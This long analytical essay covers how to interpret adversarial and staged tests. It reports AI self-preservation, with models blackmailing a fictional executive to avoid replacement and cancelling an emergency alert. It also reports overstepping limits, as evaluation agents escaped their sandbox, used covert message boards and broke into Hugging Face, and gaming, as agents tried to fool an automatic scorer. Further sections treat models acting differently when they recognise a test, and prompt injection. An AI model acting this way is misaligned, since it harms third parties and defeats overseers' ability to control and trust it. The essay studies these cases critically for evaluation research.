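A test with a known flaw can still be informative. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a real attacker could get into a certain weapon system. Call the system weak if an attacker could and sound if not. A red team then tests it with some inside help. On a weak system the test succeeds 90% of the time. On a sound one it succeeds 30% of the time, because the help sometimes gets the testers in where a real attacker would fail. Among 100 such systems, we would expect the following:

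| | Weak | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Test succeeds | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Test fails | 2 | 56 | 58 |

If the test succeeds, the system is one of the 42 in the middle row, and 18 of those are weak:

18 / 42 ≈ 0.43

After the successful test, the chance that a real attacker could get in has gone from 20% to about 43%. The success isn't proof, since the system is still more likely to be sound than weak. But officials who dismissed the test would still be using 20%, less than half the correct figure.

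How much a success raises the chance of a flaw depends on the ratio between the test's success rates on flawed and sound systems, here 90 to 30. The realism objection amounts to claiming that the rate on sound systems is higher than the testers think. If the testers had so much help that the test succeeds on 60% of sound systems, a success raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to only 27%. If it succeeds on 90% of them, the chance stays at 20%, and ignoring the result is right. An objector who wants to dismiss the finding completely has to defend that 90% rate.

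By the same arithmetic, a failed attack lowers the chance from 20% to about 3% at the original rates. But if an attack is equally likely to succeed either way, it is also equally likely to fail either way, so a failed attack provides no evidence either. An official who dismisses a test as meaningless because it broke the system therefore cannot cite a failed attack in the same test as reassurance.

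In practice, nobody knows precisely how often testers succeed against sound systems. This uncertainty matters for the Pentagon results, because testers found serious weaknesses in nearly every weapon. Either nearly all the weapons were weak or the tests made success too easy, and we can't tell which from a list of successes alone. This is probably the best argument the program officials had, but the details of the attacks weaken it. A sound system should rarely fall to a default password, however much help the testers had, so such a success is much stronger evidence of weakness than the 30% in the example would suggest.

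### When a realism objection is sound

A sound objection should meet most of the following criteria, and they apply equally to arguments about staged tests of AI models.

1. It names the condition that differed. Kernan did this when he said that the fleet was too close to shore and that its defences were off. Saying only that "the Navy would never fight this way" leaves nothing to check.
2. It explains why the attack depended on that condition. Access to design documents might explain how testers found an obscure flaw, but it has little to do with a password that took nine seconds to guess.
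3. It gives a reason to think a real opponent could not create the same condition. Spies can steal design documents, and a disloyal employee already has a login.
4. The objector applies it to welcome results as well. Anyone who discounted the sunk fleet because of errors in the simulation should also have discounted blue's success with interceptors that did not exist. The FAA's field tests, with a bomb in a half-empty bag, were unrealistic in a way that flattered the screeners.
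5. Someone retests without the disputed condition, and the objector agrees beforehand to accept the result.

The retest is the most useful of these because it can move the estimate a long way in either direction. Suppose the red team in the example tries again without inside help, and that this harder test succeeds on 70% of weak systems and 5% of sound ones. A second success would raise the chance from 43% to about 91%. A failure would lower it to about 19%, almost exactly where it started, and the objector would have been right to say that the first result depended on the help. (This assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the system is weak. If the same team repeats much the same attack, the second result is worth less.)

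Testers can avoid some of the argument by starting with only what a remote attacker would have, recording how far they get, and then adding physical access, a login and finally the design documents. They would then know the least help needed to produce each finding. If a retest is impossible or too expensive, the objection remains untested, and officials should go on using the 43%.

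## Whether artificial AI tests predict real behaviour

Alignment tests of AI models are especially open to the realism objection. The Pentagon's testers attacked actual weapons, but testing whether a model would betray its employer means making up the employer, the motive and the opportunity, and the model may treat all of it as fiction. The best-known dispute about such tests concerns a study in which models blackmailed a fictional executive.

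### The blackmail study

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that monitored a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was going to shut the model down later that day and replace it with a new system, and that he was having an affair. In the main version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, and the company was moving away from that goal.

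Anthropic ran the main version 100 times on each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail Johnson in 96% of runs, and 12 of the 16 models did so in more than half. Llama 4 Maverick did not do so in any of these runs, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

The researchers then tested the two pressures separately. In one version the company still planned to replace the model, but the replacement had the same goals and the model had no assigned goal to defend. In another the model was in no danger, but its goal conflicted with the company's, and someone claiming to represent a rival firm asked it for confidential defence blueprints. These are some of the results, as percentages of runs:

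| Model | Blackmail, with both pressures | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaked blueprints, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing when it had no goal to defend, but Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs. Qwen3 seldom blackmailed anyone but leaked the blueprints in 76% of runs, so a model's score on one scenario is a poor guide to its score on another. With both pressures removed, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked a document, in a single run.

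Anthropic also built a version in which the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models tested cancelled it in more than half of their runs. Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived". It wanted to find out whether any act was too serious for the models to consider.

### A choice between blackmail and failure

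David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, dismissed the study as "irresponsible". He said the researchers had reworked the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and that their set-up made blackmail "the only logical result" (Fox Business, *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*).

Much of this is accurate. Aengus Lynch, one of the study's researchers, described trying hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude, in a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* The fictional emails implied that staff had already tried to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models,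 made the same objection more carefully in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They argued that such a scenario reveals little about how often a model would behave this way under less contrived conditions.

Anthropic answers that it was looking for failures and did not claim to know how common they are. It removed the models' other options so that misbehaviour would take a single form, which it could count and compare across models. In the same post, it said that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them, and that it knew of no real case of this behaviour. One clear failure, however odd the conditions, is enough to disprove the claim that safety training reliably prevents blackmail, but showing that blackmail is likely takes much more evidence.

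The choice was also less forced than Sacks suggested, because a model could accept being replaced, as we would expect a human employee to do. When Anthropic added explicit instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. In the runs where it still blackmailed, the model was breaking an instruction, contrary to Sacks's claim that the AI was only following instructions. His explanation fits GPT-4.1 better, because that model blackmailed Johnson only when it had an assigned goal.

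Although Anthropic rewrote the prompts hundreds of times, the result is unlikely to be a fluke, because it recurred in 96 runs out of 100 and appeared in other companies' models. Anthropic had tuned the prompts on only two models, both its own, and six of the nine models from other developers still blackmailed Johnson in at least 67% of runs. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an essay defending the method, exaggerates this result by putting every model above 80%, when only five of the 16 were. The essay also makes a useful proposal to record how much effort testers need to produce a behaviour. A behaviour that takes hundreds of attempts to produce is probably less likely to arise by accident than one that appears on the first try.

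### Anecdotes and weak controls

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan, but did not work out how often an apt sign would turn up by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without realizing it.

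In a famous anecdote from the AI literature, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get the worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. They also give an example of an experiment with a weak control. Researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, compared them with models told to answer correctly, and presented the difference as a warning about models that hide their abilities, though it is equally consistent with models following instructions.

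These two complaints apply less to the blackmail study, which has 100 runs per model in each condition and a control with neither pressure. But the control only tests whether the threat and the goal caused the blackmail within the story. It doesn't show whether a model would have blackmailed Johnson if the board had been reachable, or if the affair had been buried among thousands of dull emails. Anthropic conceded the second point, writing that putting so many important facts close together may have made the models more likely to use all of them.

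A good way to settle this would be to rerun the test, relaxing one disputed condition at a time. Anthropic published its code, so outsiders can do this too. As a further control, Summerfield and colleagues suggest keeping a scenario's structure but changing its subject. If a model also wavers between two desserts when its instructions conflict, its wavering over an order to shut down may be a sign of muddled instructions and have little to do with self-preservation.

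The concern about exaggeration also has some basis. Anthropic had given the models in its study access to the emails they read, but Fox Business quoted Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, as saying that every model had exceeded its permissions and entered systems without authorization.

### Whether the models were acting a part

Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show that an actor wants to hurt people, and a model that responds as a threatened AI may likewise be playing a role.

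Anthropic later found evidence for part of this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without the tools an agent uses. They think the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

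The finding still matters under this explanation, because a model that takes on the role of a villain while controlling a real email account will send real threats. The practical question becomes how closely a real situation has to resemble the story before the model responds in the same way, and nobody has a good answer to it.

The same work shows how a repair can pass a retest without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas similar to the original test, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But in situations unlike those dilemmas, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In experiments on an older model, training on examples of good behaviour in such dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons brought it down to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations,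 in which the model advised a user on an ethical problem, produced the same improvement. This is better evidence of a general repair because those conversations were so unlike the test.

### How often models recognize a test

Test recognition is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for its effect on blackmail by telling Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asking it to work out which before acting. The percentages it published correspond to these numbers of runs:

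| What the model stated | Runs | Runs with blackmail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 107 | 59 | 55.1% |
| It was in an evaluation | 324 | 21 | 6.5% |
| No verdict | 69 | not given | not given |

The model blackmailed much less often when it stated that it was in a test. This seems to count against the idea that the blackmail was only play-acting, and Anthropic suggested that artificial scenarios might understate the problem. But the researchers did not randomly assign the model's verdict, and the model may have been more likely to call the scenario a test in runs where it was already heading towards a refusal. Anthropic also acknowledged that the model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour. And the 55% blackmail rate is well below the 86% or more that the same model reached when nobody raised the subject, so asking the model whether it was in a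 test probably changed its behaviour.

Newer models recognize tests more often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this recognition in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more often than its predecessors, and that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use.

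A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite, found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how recognizable tests are. The researchers asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. For every traditional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question. When GPT-5.2 took tests for scheming, it reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use.

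Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading too much into the first kind of result. An image classifier can distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones without having any information about whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, a model may be able to sort transcripts without using that ability to decide how to act.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring whether open models recognise that they are being tested, and found that the scores were barely correlated. A single score for a model's "awareness" therefore means little unless we know how the testers obtained it.

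### What recognition does to the results

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave more safely or less safely as a result. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that it may try to pass the test, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to depend on it. The model's response may depend on what it thinks the test is for. On one set of risky requests, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of safety.

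The best evidence that recognizing a test makes models look safer comes from experiments that alter this recognition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic suppressed signs of recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely in some cases to take misaligned actions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being tested made a model less likely to act covertly. It also cites work by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that saying it was being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark.

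Other researchers found much smaller effects. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of openly available models and, according to the same review, saw only a limited effect on their answers. Anthropic likewise described the behavioural effects in Claude Sonnet 5 as "modest". But experiments on what models say about being tested can miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models which learn about evaluations during training may act more safely in them even if they never mention the test.

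On balance, a model's recognition that it is being tested seems more likely to hide bad behaviour than to create it, though the size of the effect varies so much between models that nobody can apply a standard correction. This matters most for reassuring results. An official who dismisses the 96% blackmail rate because the scenario was artificial should be at least as suspicious of a rate near zero from a model that recognized the scenario as a test.

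Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on an expanded version of the blackmail test suite because the model had repeatedly said it recognized the tests as tests, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025). The company did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

More realistic tests should help, but a plausible task may matter more than lifelike detail. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* ran the agentic misalignment scenarios on a range of open models and found that whether they recognized the test depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the setting was. If that holds for other models, testers would gain more from giving the model a believable task than from making the simulated emails more realistic.

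### Capability tests without safeguards

There is a similar dispute about dangerous-capability evaluations that testers run with the safeguards off. Critics argue that ordinary users never get this version of the model, so its score exaggerates the danger.

But a test with safeguards on can measure the safeguards instead of the model's abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in independent testing, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or 55.56% if refusals counted as wrong answers. The lower figure fairly describes what a user would get, but it would seriously underestimate what the model knows and what somebody could get from it by defeating the safeguards.

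How much the safeguards reduce the risk depends on how persistent the attacker is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without safeguards completes a harmful task in 60% of attempts, and that the safeguards block 95% of attempts. Someone who tries once succeeds 3% of the time:

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

Someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

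The 3% figure is reasonable for a casual user. The unprotected score is a better starting point for a determined attacker, and the right one for someone who steals the model and runs it without filters. Developers therefore need both numbers. Even the unprotected score is an upper estimate only for the tools and effort the testers used, because a more skilled team might get more out of the same model.

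This kind of testing can do harm. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collects the arguments that followed. Beth Barnes of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, defended OpenAI's decision to test models that seldom refuse. She argued that such tests are extremely important for knowing what the most advanced models can do, and that OpenAI could easily have skipped them and reported no worrying ability.

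The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris cautioned against another conclusion that many people were drawing from the same event, that it proved current alignment training does not work. He suspected that some of the models involved had never had any, in which case their behaviour was no evidence about whether the training works. He was guessing, since OpenAI had said only that the filters against high-risk cyber activity were off. Still, a test on a model without the released version's training or filters can be excellent evidence of what the model is able to do but poor evidence of what the released version would tend to do.

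### Evidence from real use

Sacks also argued that, a year after the blackmail study, nobody had seen the behaviour "in the wild". In 2026 OpenAI published an unusually direct comparison of predictions from artificial tests with behaviour in real use.

Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, used the counts to predict how often each kind would occur after release, and compared the predictions with what happened. They did the same with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts the company had selected because earlier models had responded badly to them.

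When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed substantially from one model to the next, the simulated conversations correctly predicted whether it became more or less common in 12 of 13 cases. The challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, about what chance would produce. This part of the comparison covered only prohibited content, such as sexual material, so it is indirect evidence about invented scenarios like the blackmail one.

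Simulating deployment can also mispredict real behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, but some errors were far larger. For example, the method underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour the researchers tracked in the model, simulation did no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model.

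Simulation is also unlikely to detect very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one. An artificial scenario can produce that failure on demand, but it can't be used to estimate how rare the failure is. OpenAI therefore presents simulation as an addition to red-teaming and still relies on adversarial tests for rare and severe risks.

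The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation of OpenAI's models, had a real victim. OpenAI's later review found that its models had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into a few accounts on other outside services during other evaluations. These incidents make it hard to maintain that models take harmful, unauthorized actions only against imaginary victims. But they didn't involve blackmail, and they happened during testing, at least some of it without the usual safeguards, so they don't show how often released products would act this way.

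Sacks's point that there are no known cases of blackmail outside tests is reassuring only if someone would have noticed them. In its main study, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and found just one new kind of misalignment, the calculator trick. This is good evidence that dramatic misbehaviour is uncommon in ordinary chat. But the sample excluded business accounts and models that companies run inside their own software, where an AI agent with access to a company's email would be.

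## How known flaws come to seem acceptable

Sacks argued from a lack of incidents when he said that nobody had seen AI blackmail in real use. Organizations use the same argument about weaknesses they know to be real. Once a system has run long enough without a disaster, its known weaknesses stop seeming important. Diane Vaughan based her account of this process, the normalization of deviance, on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

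### The O-ring damage

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built the space shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The engineers had designed the joint so that the gas would never damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they found a ring that gas had partly eaten away.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) reconstructs how NASA and Thiokol dealt with this and later damage. They went through roughly the same cycle each time.

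1. An anomaly appears, and engineers formally record it as a possible danger.
2. They analyse it. Tests on deliberately cut rings, for example, showed that a joint would still seal with deeper damage than any yet seen, and the engineers treated the difference as a safety margin.
3. Managers accept the risk in an official review, and the shuttle flies.
4. The shuttle returns, and the accepted damage becomes a precedent. Engineers judge the next anomaly against it instead of against the original standard, which was no damage at all.

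The damage got worse, but only a little with each new case. In January 1985, after a launch with the joints at 53°F (12°C), engineers found soot where gas had blown past a primary ring. Thiokol told NASA that the next flight could show the same damage and that this was acceptable. That April a primary ring failed to seal at all, and gas eroded the backup ring for the first time. NASA formally restricted launches, then waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

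The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected the claim that the eroded O-rings still had a safety margin. The rings were not supposed to erode, he argued, so any erosion was a sign that the engineers didn't understand the joint. They could not reliably infer from one partly eroded ring how safe the next would be.

Nobody had to be careless or dishonest for this to happen. Vaughan told Astronomy that NASA kept finding problems and fixing them until "accepting the failure was normal and routine". She told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as plainly deviant can become normal to people inside an organization.

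### The teleconference before launch

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA because freezing weather was forecast. They recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. One NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, and the most senior of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections.

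Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that his side had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. At an ordinary launch review, the contractor had to show that the shuttle was safe. This difference decides the outcome when the evidence is incomplete. An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster cannot prove that a launch will fail, even though nobody who shared that estimate would call the launch safe.

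The engineers' case also looked weak. Gas had blown past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C) too, so NASA's managers could argue that cold was not the cause. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* concludes that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade them. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a firm "no-go below 53°F" softened into a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

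Better data were available, because the discussion that evening had concentrated on flights with damage and left out those without any. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. On all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, rings in the main joints had suffered heat damage. Only 3 of the 19 warmer flights had such damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 0.4%:

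C(19,3) / C(23,7) = 969 / 245,157 ≈ 0.004

C(23,7) is the number of ways to choose seven flights from 23, and C(19,3) is the number of those choices that include the four coldest. The calculation slightly exaggerates the strength of the pattern, because the 63°F dividing line comes from the same data. Even so, the pattern is good evidence that cold was dangerous, and the launch would be far colder than any of these flights.

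### Whether managers knowingly gambled

According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan found from the documents that the managers followed their organization's norms, broke no rules and did not gamble with lives they understood to be at risk. The popular explanation had been that they knowingly risked the crew's lives under pressure to keep to a schedule. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her view that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". Analysis of the damage, and the missions that succeeded despite it, had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly.

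The written record supports her. Managers reported the damage in formal reviews that their superiors could read, which they would have had little reason to do if they were concealing a gamble. Engineers, including some who objected to the last flight, had also approved earlier flights with damaged rings.

Her account of normalization explains the decisions from 1981 to 1985 well, but it only partly explains the decision to launch. By the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers did not regard the risk as normal, and they said so. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled them to accommodate a major customer, which suggests commercial pressure more than a shared belief that the launch was safe. But those managers had also spent years hearing that some damage was acceptable, and they may have sincerely thought the engineers were being too cautious.

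The threat of punishment might deter a manager who is knowingly gambling, but probably not one who thinks the risk is ordinary. Replacing the managers may not help either. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. Vaughan saw a similar decision process in the Challenger accident 17 years earlier.

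### How much 24 safe flights can prove

All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last had returned safely. That record seems reassuring, but it is compatible with a very dangerous vehicle. Suppose the chance of losing the shuttle is p on every flight, and that flights are independent. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴. To find the highest risk compatible with the record at 95% confidence, we look for the p that would produce so good a record only 5% of the time:

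(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So the record could not rule out a risk of about 12% per flight, or roughly one loss in every eight or nine flights.

The space shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger accident. Feynman reported that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight varied within NASA and its contractors, from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% under the engineers' estimate and almost 100% under management's, so the record was hardly any help in choosing between them. To rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. It eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1.5%.

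### Why near misses reassure people

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Each flight that came back with a damaged O-ring was arguably a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, ran a series of experiments to test whether people treat near misses as warnings or successes.

In one study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. Participants were judging the manager by the result, even though the near miss turned out well because of luck.

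Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies tested whether near misses also change decisions. Participants chose between a riskier and a safer option in a scenario about operating a Mars rover. In one experiment, everyone received the same data about failures, and one group also read a closing paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to take the riskier option.

They apparently did so without lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley distinguished that calculated probability from how risky a situation feels, and concluded that near misses mainly reduced the feeling of risk. If this is correct, giving managers an accurate probability may not be enough, because they can accept the number and still feel safe.

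Tinsley and Dillon later extended the work with Matthew Cronin. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces part of their summary. The three researchers found that people underestimate later danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The way someone writes up a near miss could therefore affect what readers do about it.

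This follow-up provides useful support, but it isn't an independent replication because two of its three researchers ran the original experiments. Choices in a scenario are also weaker evidence than decisions by managers with real budgets and deadlines. The experiments make it plausible that near misses encourage risk-taking in organizations, but we can't use them to estimate how much. Tinsley has since acknowledged that organizations sometimes fail to learn from near misses because of poor leadership, as well as these more basic psychological causes.

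It isn't always a mistake to feel safer after a success. Suppose we think a joint is equally likely to be sound, with a 1% risk of disaster per flight, or flawed, with a 10% risk. Our overall estimate is 5.5%. If all we learn is that one flight came back safely, the estimate should fall slightly, to about 5.3%. Now suppose the flight came back with damage, and that such damage turns up on 10% of safe flights with a sound joint and 40% of safe flights with a flawed one. The chance that the joint is flawed rises from 50% to 78%:

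(0.90 × 0.40) / (0.90 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.78

The estimated risk for the next flight rises to about 8%. Counting this flight as a success would wrongly lower the estimate.

### When an opponent chooses the moment

The 12% calculation treats every flight as a test of the O-rings, which is reasonable because every launch put hot gas behind them. But a day without an attack doesn't test a defence against attackers. Suppose a company goes 24 months without a breach, and attackers made a serious attempt in only two of those months. The record then contains two trials instead of 24:

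1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 0.78

Even if 78% of serious attempts would succeed, the company would still have about a 5% chance of a record this clean. The company probably wouldn't know how many attempts there had been. It might also not have noticed a successful one, just as the operators of one Pentagon system didn't notice testers who worked inside it for weeks.

An opponent who knows about a weakness may also wait to exploit it until the target is more valuable or the defenders are less careful, so past attempts may be a poor sample of future ones. An adversarial test partly solves this problem by supplying attempts. The 31 simulated bombs at Frankfurt were much better evidence about the screeners than thousands of flights on which nobody had packed a bomb.

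Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has reported many flaws in AI products, applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in 2025. An agent that reads web pages or email can follow instructions an attacker has planted in them, a weakness called prompt injection. Developers knew about it and had no complete fix. Rehberger argued that companies were nevertheless letting agents take consequential actions with less and less human checking, because the agents had behaved well so far. He thought they were mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

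The statistics support his main point. An agent's record of handling 10,000 harmless emails correctly is almost no evidence of how it would handle a hostile one. It is less clear that every such user is discounting the risk. Someone who lets an agent sort restaurant bookings may reasonably decide that the time saved is worth an occasional mishap. The same person may then give the agent access to a bank account because the bookings went well, even though the bookings did not test the new risk. That decision is much closer to what happened at NASA.

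### Warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, came after several warning signs inside OpenAI. In the evaluation that led to it, agents in isolated environments had to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and many were given tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

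The agents turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, although they were not supposed to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

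OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates for the earlier signs:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have noticed at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote a file into the package store, the first known case | Nobody | None |
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to get internet access by attacking the store, and failed | Nobody | None |
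| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving one another requests for help | Nobody | None |
| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | None reported |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | On-call responders, who traced it to a test whose agents were using the message board | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
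| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the store, and an investigation found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Security responders | They took the store offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt the store |

Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the on-call staff let the earlier test continue.

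Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Another security alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July, after finding stolen Hugging Face credentials among their files, OpenAI connected the agents to the attack.

A similar episode happened outside the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The independent researchers who uncovered the activity found that it stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that OpenAI's staff had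 found out and shut the agents down. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki, so we can't tell whether it had this additional warning before July.

### Normalization or a lack of monitoring

Lack of monitoring is the best explanation for the first few weeks. OpenAI had automatic monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but used them mainly on models that helped its staff write code, rather than on models in training and tests. It found the events of April and early May only when it went back through the records, so it could not have come to accept these departures from its standards at the time.

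OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. It also assumes that the people who got the alert would have stopped the test, which the people who got an alert in June did not do.

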